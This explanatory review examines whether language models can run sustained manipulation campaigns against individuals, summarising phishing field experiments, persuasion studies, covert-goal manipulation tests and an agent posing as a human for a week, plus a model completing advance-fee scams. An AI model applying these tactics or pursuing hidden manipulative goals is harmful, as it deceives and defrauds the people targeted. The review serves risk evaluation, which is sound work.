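# Can language models run sustained manipulation campaigns against specific people?

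## What is a sustained manipulation campaign, and what would a model need to run one?

A sustained manipulation campaign is a series of exchanges, over days or longer, in which someone tries to get one thing from a particular person (the target), such as a payment, a password or a secret. Fraudsters run such campaigns for money, and intelligence services run them to recruit sources. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write fluent personal messages in many languages. This raises the question of whether a model could run a whole campaign by choosing or accepting a target, winning the person's trust over many messages, and getting them to act against their own interests.

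Whether models can run long campaigns matters because these campaigns have so far needed a lot of human labour, much of it coerced. UN Geneva's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026) cites credible estimates that at least 300,000 people work in the region's scam operations. Many are trafficking victims. They work to quotas for up to 19 hours a day, and managers punish those who fall short with beatings and worse. Separate units find targets, write scripts and move the money.

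Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, showed how the cost of approaching each target limits fraud. If a scammer spends C on each person approached and nets G from each one who pays, approaching everybody is profitable only when the share of people who would pay is greater than C / (G + C). If one person in a hundred would pay, each success has to net more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. Spam costs almost nothing per recipient, so spammers write to everyone. A deception that takes weeks of somebody's time has a high C, so the scammer has to pick targets carefully and leave most potential victims alone.

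In an invented example, a scammer who gains $20,000 from each success and spends $500 on labour per target needs about one target in 41 to pay to break even. If a model cuts the cost to $5, one in 4,001 is enough, so many more people become worth targeting. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that language models let attackers tailor an attack to each user, where previously they had to use whatever worked on the most people. They also found that some of their demonstrations were still too expensive to scale widely in 2025.

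### What counts as manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines terms that later tests at Google DeepMind build on. It defines persuasion as any attempt to shape what someone believes or does that the person could in theory resist. Coercion differs because a threat, such as one of violence, leaves the person no real choice. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

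Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the target's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues count a model's output as manipulative when it meets three conditions: it is likely to change or reinforce someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences; it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to degrade the person's decision-making or their autonomy in making the decision. A manipulator may bypass reasoning, as when a large sum mentioned early in a conversation shifts someone's sense of what a normal investment is. They may also stir up a fear or desire that the person consciously feels and acts on against their better judgement.

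Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as one form of manipulation, which can also work through true statements. For example, someone who accurately reminds a lonely man that his children never call may be doing so to make him easier to influence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, keep this scheme and emphasize the target's deliberation. In their account, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny.

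In practice, legitimate persuasion and manipulation can be mixed. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while also shaming the client's body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation somewhat differently, as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, and notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Romance fraud is clearly manipulation under either definition, because the scammer uses a false identity throughout, but it is hard to detect from any single message. A question about someone's day is manipulative only because of the plan behind it, so a judge who reads messages one at a time will miss most of the manipulation.

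Security researchers mostly use the term social engineering for deceiving or pressuring people into giving up money, information or access. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of language models in cybersecurity, describes phishing as a common form in which the attacker imitates a trusted organisation or person so that the victim shares a password, clicks a malicious link or transfers funds. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient. A spear phishing message can start a campaign, but it is only a single attempt on its own.

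El-Sayed and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's autonomy, whatever the person ends up doing. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or action, such as lost savings. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, whereas outcome harm depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the result goes against the target's interests. Honest persuasion can also lead to outcome harm, as when someone follows sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy. Researchers can look for process harm by counting manipulative tactics in transcripts, but to study outcomes they have to change what real people believe or do, and they cannot ethically do anything that would seriously harm those people.

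### The stages of a campaign

Any campaign requires roughly the same steps: choosing a target, researching them, making first contact, building trust, making a request, and escalating to larger requests. Romance-baiting scams include all of these steps. The fraudster builds an emotional bond with the victim over weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. The paper divides the scam into three phases: Hook, Line and Sinker.

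The Hook covers first contact, research and the choice of target, in that order. Workers send messages in bulk, often pretending to have texted a wrong number, and research whoever answers. One survivor described having to learn each person's name, age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations, after which the team decided whether to continue. The teams look for people who have money and seem susceptible, which they infer from signs such as loneliness and a lack of scepticism. They solve Herley's selection problem by hand, dropping people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts.

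A campaign against a named official or employee would start with research on that person. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Privacy* that an attacker could instruct a model to infer sensitive attributes from a person's public posts, which would reduce the work this research takes.

During the Line, which takes weeks or months, the worker becomes part of the target's daily routine. The persona is usually attractive, wealthy and self-made, with a consistent history and interests that match the target's. The worker brings up investing gradually, in a way that sounds like mentoring. Once the target's trust looks secure, the Sinker begins and the worker hands the conversation to a senior specialist. The target joins a fraudulent investment platform, sees early gains and can often withdraw real money, which makes the platform seem credible. The scammers then ask for larger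 sums. When the target tries to withdraw that money, the scammers invent fees or freeze the account to extract more. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) divides fraud differently, into planning, intelligence gathering, falsification, engagement and execution, evasion, and scaling. This list is useful because it includes campaign work that never appears in the chat, such as avoiding detection and producing false material to support the story.

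Still, most of the labour in romance-baiting goes into conversation. Gressel and colleagues used insider accounts and staffing data to reconstruct the structure of one division in Myanmar, which had about 300 people. They found that 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line, while the rest handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and the technical systems. That percentage comes from a single division, but it fits the wider interviews, in which low-level workers always carried out the first two phases and senior staff always took over for the extraction. A model that could manage only the Hook and the Line would therefore replace most of the workforce without asking anyone for money.

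### Why a chatbot is not enough

A language model by itself produces text in response to text. With a chat window attached, it can draft a persuasive message or keep up a pleasant conversation. Gressel and colleagues found they needed much more than this to build a system that could talk with volunteers for a week while posing as a human.

A bare chatbot only responds to prompts, so the campaign ends if the target goes quiet. The model can also take in only so much text at once, so details from the first days drop out of later conversations unless another component stores them. Nor does its input show how much time has passed between messages, since a reply reaches the model as the same text whether it comes after a minute or a week.

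Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues measured this last weakness in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025). They gave models conversations in which the time gap before the final question varied, and checked whether each model looked up fresh information or relied on what it had already found. Human annotators had judged which choice made sense. Without time stamps, the models did about as well as random guessing, which scores 50% on their measure. With time stamps, no model scored above 65%.

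*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), a study of models negotiating under time limits, splits the missing skill into three parts: knowing how much time has passed and remains, anticipating how the other side's behaviour changes over time, and adjusting strategy to match. A manipulator probably needs anticipation most, because it has to judge whether a target's three days of silence mean suspicion or a busy week. Neither study involved manipulation, and both predate the models of late 2026, so I would not treat their results as a limit on what current systems can do.

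Neither study involved manipulation, and both predate the models of late 2026, so they are better evidence of a problem designers have to work around than of a lasting limit.

Designers build a language model agent by connecting a model to memory, tools and instructions so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes the usual three additions. Planning lets the agent break a large task into steps and revise them as it goes. Memory carries information beyond a single prompt. Tool use lets the agent act outside the conversation, for instance by searching the web or sending an email.

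Gressel and colleagues built an agent that used such parts to fill the gaps. One component wrote replies, and another controlled their style and timing. A third decided whether to write first after a long silence. A fourth summarised each day's conversation and loaded the agenda for the next day. The agent ran on ordinary commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both old by the standards of late 2026.

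Such an agent would also have some advantages over a single fraudulent email. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a model can adjust its strategy to each reply and, over a long conversation, influence someone in steps too small to notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that agents can do research, buy things and contact third parties, so one could, for example, order a present for a target.

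### Four tests for a yes

To show that a model can run a sustained manipulation campaign, a demonstration would have to pass four tests together:

- The campaign lasts. The exchanges continue for days or longer, the agent keeps its story straight, and the target goes on answering.
- The campaign fits one person. The agent uses what it learns about this target to decide what to say and when, and would treat another target differently.
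- The agent works without a human operator. Someone may name the target and the goal, but nobody writes, picks or approves the messages along the way.
- The target gives up something costly, such as money, confidential information or access to a system. A click on a harmless link does not count.

Researchers have mostly tested these one or two at a time. The agent in the experiment by Gressel and colleagues kept going for seven days, but its final request was for the participant to install a harmless app. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with small real stakes and 10,101 participants, each of whom had at most one conversation with the model. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), models worked without human help to run an advance-fee scam, in which the victim pays up front for something that never arrives. The target paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, but other language models played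 the targets, and the median successful scam reached payment by the third turn. The experiment tested autonomy and payment, so it has little bearing on whether a model could hold someone's trust for a month.

If one agent can keep a stranger chatting for a week and another can extract a quick payment, that doesn't show that either could do both in one campaign. A request for a large sum gives the target a reason to stop and check, or to ask a friend, and a long campaign gives them more time to do so. The first agent never had to ask for money, and the second left the target little time to check.

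Studies also differ in what they measure. Efficacy is how often an attempt changes the target's beliefs or behaviour. When the manipulator makes a specific request, researchers can report a compliance rate, the share of targets who do what it asks. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Akbulut and colleagues measured both efficacy and propensity, once with the model explicitly told to manipulate and once with it given only a hidden goal, and found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. They call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because participants may have changed their minds in response to the honest arguments in the conversation as well as the manipulative ones.

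A model that is more willing to run a scam can likewise succeed less often when it does. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, the model Muse went through with the scam in 65 of its 120 conversations and obtained payment in 89% of those, while Sonnet went through with it in all 120 and obtained payment in 65%.

Which measurement matters depends on the threat. A criminal will tell the model to manipulate, so the relevant measurements are whether it obeys and how well the attempt works. For a company whose assistant might start manipulating customers unprompted, propensity is the first thing to check. None of these measures uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker could by other means. A scam worker who pastes a target's messages into a chatbot and sends back its drafts may get considerable uplift from a system that fails the autonomy test completely.

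## How well do models research a target and write the first message?

Researching a target and writing the first message are the parts of a campaign most often tested on real people. Experimenters usually email volunteers or employees a tracked link and record the click rate, the share of recipients who click. This measure is popular because it is easy to collect and because the link can lead to an explanation, so nobody loses anything.

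Automated research on targets predates chatbots. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a tool that Seymour and Tully presented in 2018. It picked out social media users who seemed likely to fall for phishing and wrote to them about topics from their timelines. The paper reports that between 30% and 66% of targets clicked in one experiment.

In early tests of large language models, people still wrote better phishing emails than the models did. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested emails offering a Starbucks gift card on 112 university participants. GPT-4's email got a click rate of 30–44%, while one that people designed using a published set of rules for deceptive emails got 69–79%. Combining GPT-4 with those rules gave 43–81%, and an ordinary phishing email got 19–28%. The lower figure in each range counts every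 participant, and the upper one excludes those who never responded to anything and may not have read their email. The participants had signed up for a study that paid in gift cards, which probably made the offer more believable. GPT-4 did no research on individuals, so the experiment tested only its writing.

### The 2024 experiment

A year later, much the same team added the research step in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), which tested 101 people. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, came out in February 2026 with the same participants and click rates, so its results apply to the models of 2024.

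The team recruited through flyers and university mailing lists, offering $5 as a gift card or a charity donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The team told them only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that it had tracked their clicks.

The system had three main parts. A research agent built on GPT-4o searched the web for the participant, usually read two to five sources, and wrote a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then turned the profile into an email, following a long set of instructions that people had written in advance. A third part sent the email and logged any click. The process was "fully automated" in the sense that nobody worked on the individual emails, though people still supplied the list of targets and designed the general approach.

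Heiding and colleagues judged 88% of the profiles to be accurate and sufficiently detailed. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described somebody else. The team graded the profiles itself, and the agent's research was easier because participants had stated where they worked or studied and academics tend to have public web pages. Still, the system saved a lot of labour. Two of the researchers did the same job by hand for four targets and needed about 34 minutes per person, including 23 minutes of research. The automated system cost about four cents per email.

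The team assigned participants at random to four groups. Three of the 26 people who got a generic scam email clicked (12%), compared with 13 of the 24 who got an email written by human experts (54%) and 14 of the 26 who got a fully automated one (54%). In the fourth group, people checked the AI's work before it was sent, and 14 of 25 recipients clicked (56%). The checkers corrected the research in 8% of cases and edited the text in 48%, mostly changing a word or two, so this group received nearly the same treatment as the fully automated group.

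### Did the AI match human experts?

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the automated emails performed "on par" with those of human experts, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* repeats the comparison in its review of how AI helps phishers. The groups were so small that the similar results could easily be due to chance.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true click rates that fit the data reasonably well. (If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.) For the automated emails, the observed rate p is 14/26, or 0.538, and the group size n is 26. The simplest method first calculates the standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary by chance:

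√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.538 × 0.462/26) ≈ 0.098

The interval is p ± 1.96 standard errors, which is 0.538 ± 0.192, or about 35% to 73%. The team's error bars use the Wilson method, which works better in small samples and gives 35% to 71%.

The human experts' rate is about as uncertain, with a standard error of 0.102. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is √(0.098² + 0.102²) ≈ 0.141. The observed difference is 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 28 points in the experts' favour to 27 points in the AI's favour. The experiment found no difference, but it could easily have missed a large one. Narrowing the margin to ten points either way would take about 190 people per group.

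The automated emails' advantage over the generic phishing email is much better established, at 42 points with an interval of roughly 20 to 65.

The human comparison was also weaker than "human experts" suggests. The researchers wrote one email about an interdisciplinary research project and sent it to everybody in the group, while the AI researched each recipient. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting mistake turned the whole end of the message into a link. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the correct version. Chance could explain that gap, but the 54% click rate depends heavily on a handful of people.

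The evidence that AI-written emails work as well as human-written ones is stronger for emails that aren't tailored to individuals. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails sent from inside the organisation worked as well as those written by communications professionals. Neither experiment shows how a model compares with an expert who studies each target.

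### A test on 7,700 employees

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, published at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. They ran the experiment as part of compulsory phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university, with 7,741 employees on the list. Employees did not give individual consent and could not withdraw, but the university's administration and staff council approved the training, and data protection officers approved the research. One week before the first emails, the university warned everyone that an exercise was coming and told them to delete anything suspicious.

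The system started with only an email address. It searched the web for the address, read up to five pages, wrote a profile, chose a suitable sender from a list of invented people, and composed an email. The search found public information on 4,010 employees, or 52%. The system had nothing to personalise with for the other 48%. This limit could not have appeared in the 2024 experiment, because its participants had described themselves when they signed up.

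For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote individual emails to 100 randomly chosen employees. The researcher had the same information as the models and spent five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing each email. Other employees received a generic email, either a password-reset notice written by people or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

| | Heiding and colleagues, 2024 experiment | Czybik and colleagues |
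|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 university volunteers | 7,741 university employees |
| What they expected | Marketing emails tailored to them | A phishing exercise |
| Clicks on generic emails | 3 of 26 (12%) | 144 of 3,653 (3.9%) |
| Clicks on human spear phishing | 13 of 24 (54%), one shared text | 24 of 99 (24.2%), written individually |
| Clicks on automated spear phishing | 14 of 26 (54%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
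| Cost per automated email | About 4 cents | About 3 cents |

The large study's percentages are shares of delivered emails. Czybik and colleagues give the automated rate as 10.0% of emails sent.

The human expert clearly did better in this study. The 95% interval for the expert's click rate runs from about 16% to 33%, well above the automated rate. Since both worked from the same information, the expert must have made better use of it. But the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the largest had 14 billion parameters. Czybik and colleagues chose them to represent an attacker who avoids commercial services. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than these models did. The strongest models of late 2026 may well close part of the gap, though we can't tell from this experiment how much.

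Czybik and colleagues also report that personalisation almost tripled clicks compared with generic phishing, but this overstates the gain because most of the people who got generic emails were employees with no public information, who clicked less often than their colleagues. The team also sent generic emails to 600 employees who had public information, and 32 of the 547 emails that arrived drew a click (5.9%). Compared with this group, automated spear phishing got about 1.8 times as many clicks, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.5. Topic may explain part of this difference, since the personalised emails were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were about passwords and surveys.

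More information about a target did not lead to more clicks. Automated emails got a click rate of 12.7% among people with the shortest profiles, 12.1% in the middle group and 6.3% among those with the longest. Generic emails got 5.5% in that last group, so personalisation added almost nothing there. Czybik and colleagues found that with longer profiles the models paraphrased more and drifted from the person's interests, which made the emails vaguer. Generic emails did equally well among people with the longest and the shortest profiles (10 clicks from 183 delivered emails in each group). Those numbers are small, but they fit the idea that the models handled long profiles badly better than the idea that people with a large public presence are more careful with email.

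### Why the click rates differ so much

Even the generic email in the 2024 experiment got a higher click rate than the automated spear phishing at TU Braunschweig. The setting matters a lot, so neither 54% nor 10% is a general success rate for AI phishing.

Recruitment and consent probably explain much of the difference. Heiding and colleagues wrote to people who had signed up for emails suited to their interests and had no reason to expect a trick. The employees at TU Braunschweig had just received a warning, and the university had run two similar exercises in 2024, with click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by Baillon and colleagues, in which people clicked more often when nobody had warned them. Some of the Braunschweig addresses may also have belonged to staff who were on holiday or no longer used them.

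The pretext, the story an email tells to justify its request, also mattered. An invitation to join a research project suits students and researchers who have just described their field to a research team. The Braunschweig employees included administrators and technicians, who may have found an academic invitation less tempting.

Both experiments measure how people react to emails that have already reached them, so spam filters can't explain the lower rates in the large study. Czybik and colleagues arranged for the university's filter to let their emails through, and in a separate check it flagged only one of 3,949. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails through ordinary filters, which blocked none of the AI-written ones. They had already dropped or reworded generic emails that filters blocked in pilot tests.

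The weaker models at TU Braunschweig presumably explain some of the remaining difference, but they can't explain all of it, because the human-written emails also did much worse there than in the 2024 experiment.

### Do more personal details help?

The Braunschweig profiles varied in length because some employees had more information online, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount of detail. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for their job details, a colleague's first name, and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote each person a set of emails with four levels of detail. Participants, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, rated how convincing they were and said what they would do with each one.

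When the message mentioned only the person's workplace, 31.9% of responses were to open the link. Adding their name and job title raised this to 36.4%, adding their responsibilities left it nearly the same at 36.3%, and adding the colleague and the project raised it to 43.0%. Only the most detailed level differed clearly from the least detailed. These figures are stated intentions from people who had been told what they were looking at, so they are weak evidence of how many would click in a real inbox.

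Wrong details made participants suspicious. One distrusted an email about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". Others noticed that the message came through the wrong channel, for instance because a colleague would have phoned or used Microsoft Teams. Of the 62 comments about the channel, 58 gave it as a reason for suspicion. The research errors in the field experiments are therefore more serious than their frequency suggests, since a message with a false detail may do worse than one with no details.

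Among responses other than opening the link, reports of phishing fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while deletions rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, security teams would find personalised phishing harder to spot, because deleting an email doesn't alert them to it.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also relied on people's opinions. The researchers generated emails from public social media data but considered it ethically problematic to test them on the people concerned. Instead, one group of participants rated AI-written emails and another rated real spear phishing emails. Such ratings can show whether a message looks genuine, but a rater who isn't the target can't tell whether the personal details are right.

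Neither of these 2026 papers counted real clicks, and Francia and colleagues used a model from 2024. The field experiments at the universities used models from 2024 and early 2025. It is therefore unclear how much better current models are at this task, though their general abilities have improved a great deal.

### Older adults

Other groups lose more to fraud than university staff and students. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written phishing on 108 older volunteers, recruited through a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to join a study about emails, and each received one to three messages.

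Twelve people, or 11%, clicked the link. Heiding and Lermen describe them as "compromised", but the link led only to a page explaining the study. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, the reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. The experiment therefore tested AI drafts selected by people, and the emails were templates sent without any research on the recipients.

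Reuters also cites a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients send simulated phishing to their own employees. In those tests, 5.8% of emails succeeded. The 11% isn't comparable because it is a share of people, many of whom got more than one email. Per email, the older adults' click rate was 12 out of 268, or 4.5%. The experiment shows that chatbot-written emails can get clicks from older people, even from volunteers who knew they were in a study and may have been more careful than usual. It included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made the phishing more effective.

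### What a click measures

A click shows that a message was believable or interesting enough for someone to open the link. Most attacks also need the person to do something else, such as enter a password or make a payment. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* notes that a click alone is often not enough to compromise a system, because security software checks links and stops automatic downloads.

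Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link leads to a payoff, so for their economic model they used figures from legitimate online marketing, where 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale or similar result. If phishing worked the same way, a click rate of 54% would mean that the attacker profits from 0.3% to 4.3% of recipients. The true figure could lie outside that range, since someone who has fallen for the email may be easier to deceive again, or may become suspicious on seeing the website.

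Clicking on a scam message doesn't always lead to a loss. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician and one of the volunteers, clicked on an offer of discounts and told Reuters that he didn't really need a discount. The previous Christmas, he had entered his credit card details in a real scam to pay a fake delivery fee, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

Click rates also measure some threats better than others. A 10% click rate is very good for an attacker who wants to get into an organisation through any of its employees. At TU Braunschweig, it meant 330 people. But if the attacker wants one particular person, the first email fails about nine times in ten at that rate, and a failed attempt may put that person on guard.

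A sustained campaign depends on whether the target writes back and keeps writing, which none of these experiments measured. They ended the deception at the click or soon after, before any trust could develop. If a recipient ignored the link but replied with a question about the research project, the email would count as a failure, even though a scammer could use that reply to continue the conversation.

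## How far can a model move someone in a single conversation?

Persuasion experiments show part of what a conversation can add to a first message. Typically, participants recruited through a survey website rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model for about ten minutes, and rate their agreement again. The effect is the difference in points between these participants and a control group that discussed something unrelated.

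### Open persuasion

The largest study of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about political issues. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points on average. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

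The most persuasive of eight strategies was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Models using it shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. When the March 2025 GPT-4o used this strategy, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, down from 78% with other strategies. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

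Models also do better than people who are paid to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a ten-question quiz that paid participants for correct answers. On each question, a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Some participants faced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others faced a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. People who took the quiz alone got 30% of the answers wrong. They got 38% wrong when a human was trying to mislead them, and 45% wrong when Claude was.

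Claude started the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point per question, mostly when it was arguing for wrong answers. After a participant had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, compliance with Claude fell from 73% to 61%. Rejecting a human's false argument made no such difference. This suggests that long deceptions may be hard to sustain, because they give the target many more chances to catch a lie. However, Claude had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, whereas a scammer can avoid easily checked claims until making the one the scam depends on.

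Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set newer models against much stronger human opponents. On ten UK policy issues, the models beat ordinary survey workers by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

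The models' lead came from how much they could write. They sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When a further experiment limited the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had trained against it. An agent posing as a human friend would face the same limits, because people don't text 300 words in a second. It would lose the advantage measured here, but it might still argue as well as a trained debater, who is far more skilled than the people a scam operation can usually hire.

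The effects fade, but part of them can last for months. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading matters less to a fraudster than to a political campaign, because the effect only has to last until the victim pays. A scammer who spends weeks building trust can also keep renewing the effect.

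### Does it help to know the target?

Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a model becomes when it has information about the person it is talking to. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that short AI-written appeals worked better when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 debate people online. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that models with a few demographic facts were markedly more persuasive than humans. It also cites Hackenburg and Margetts's (2024) experiment on political messages, in which tailoring added little to generic messages that were already persuasive.

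The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the largest test of whether tailoring a conversation to the participant makes it more persuasive. It tried three methods. The first gave the model the participant's initial rating and their explanation for it. The second trained the model on conversations labelled with such information and with details such as age and party. The third used this information to choose the most promising of several draft replies. Across the three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment.

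As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the studies differ in what they count as personalisation, which may explain some of the disagreement. The format may matter too. A short advertisement has room for only one appeal, so it helps to know in advance which one will suit the reader. In a conversation, people state their objections, so even a model that starts with no information about them can soon learn what those objections are and answer them.

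Research on a target may still be useful in a long campaign. Romance-baiting teams use it to decide whom to pursue and when to ask for money. Persuasion experiments assign people to conversations at random and fix the request in advance, so they can't measure the value of either decision.

### Hidden aims

To study manipulation, researchers have to give the model an aim that the participant doesn't know about. In an early example from 2024, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked paid participants to chat with the first Gemini models. In one test, the model secretly tried to get them to do something suspicious, such as open a link or run code. Those models are several generations old, so the tests are now mainly of interest as a precursor.

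Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each participant dealt with one of three topics. In the policy experiments, they considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a stable fund and a riskier one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements, one of which worked better but had more side effects.

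The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups of roughly equal size. The first group talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as steering them towards the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The second group talked to a model that had the same kind of covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and that was told not to deceive anyone or make things up. The third group read a set of information cards instead. The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments measure how much more a model influences people than slanted reading material does.

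The researchers measured belief change in two ways. They counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned the model's way moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They counted a belief as flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint.

Participants then faced two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. One was whether to do something free, such as sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. The other involved their bonus for taking part. In the policy experiments, they could donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could invest an extra $1 in the plan they had just made, and in the health experiments, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

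Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the finance experiments, 713 people in the first group invested some of their bonus and 431 did not, so the odds were 713/431, or about 1.65. Among those who read the cards, 531 invested and 489 did not, so the odds were 531/489, or about 1.09. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.52. Odds ratios tend to look more dramatic than percentages, and this one corresponds to 62% of people investing instead of 52%.

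In the table, the first number in each cell is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model given only a covert goal. A value of 1 means the model did no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Free commitment (petition or advice) | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
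| Money committed | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Both models clearly changed people's beliefs about policy and finance more than the cards did. The effects on behaviour were smaller. Finance was the only topic on which the models clearly got more people to commit money than the cards did. In the policy experiments, about 15% of people donated after talking to either model and 12% after reading the cards, but that difference could be due to chance.

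The strangest result came from the health experiment, where people who talked to a model that had only a covert goal were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards (50% against 58%). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on medical topics may have made the model stick closely to its instructions. Participants rated it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the models in the other experiments. The health cards may also have been unusually convincing because they were written as reviews from a focus group.

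The cards probably explain much of the difference between topics. King (2026), in Google DeepMind's summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that the AI was least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but not in raw percentages. Among people who already leaned its way, the model told to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of 59% on health, 56% on policy and 49% on finance. Finance has the highest odds ratio because the finance cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs. I would therefore be cautious about concluding that people are easier to manipulate about money than about their health.

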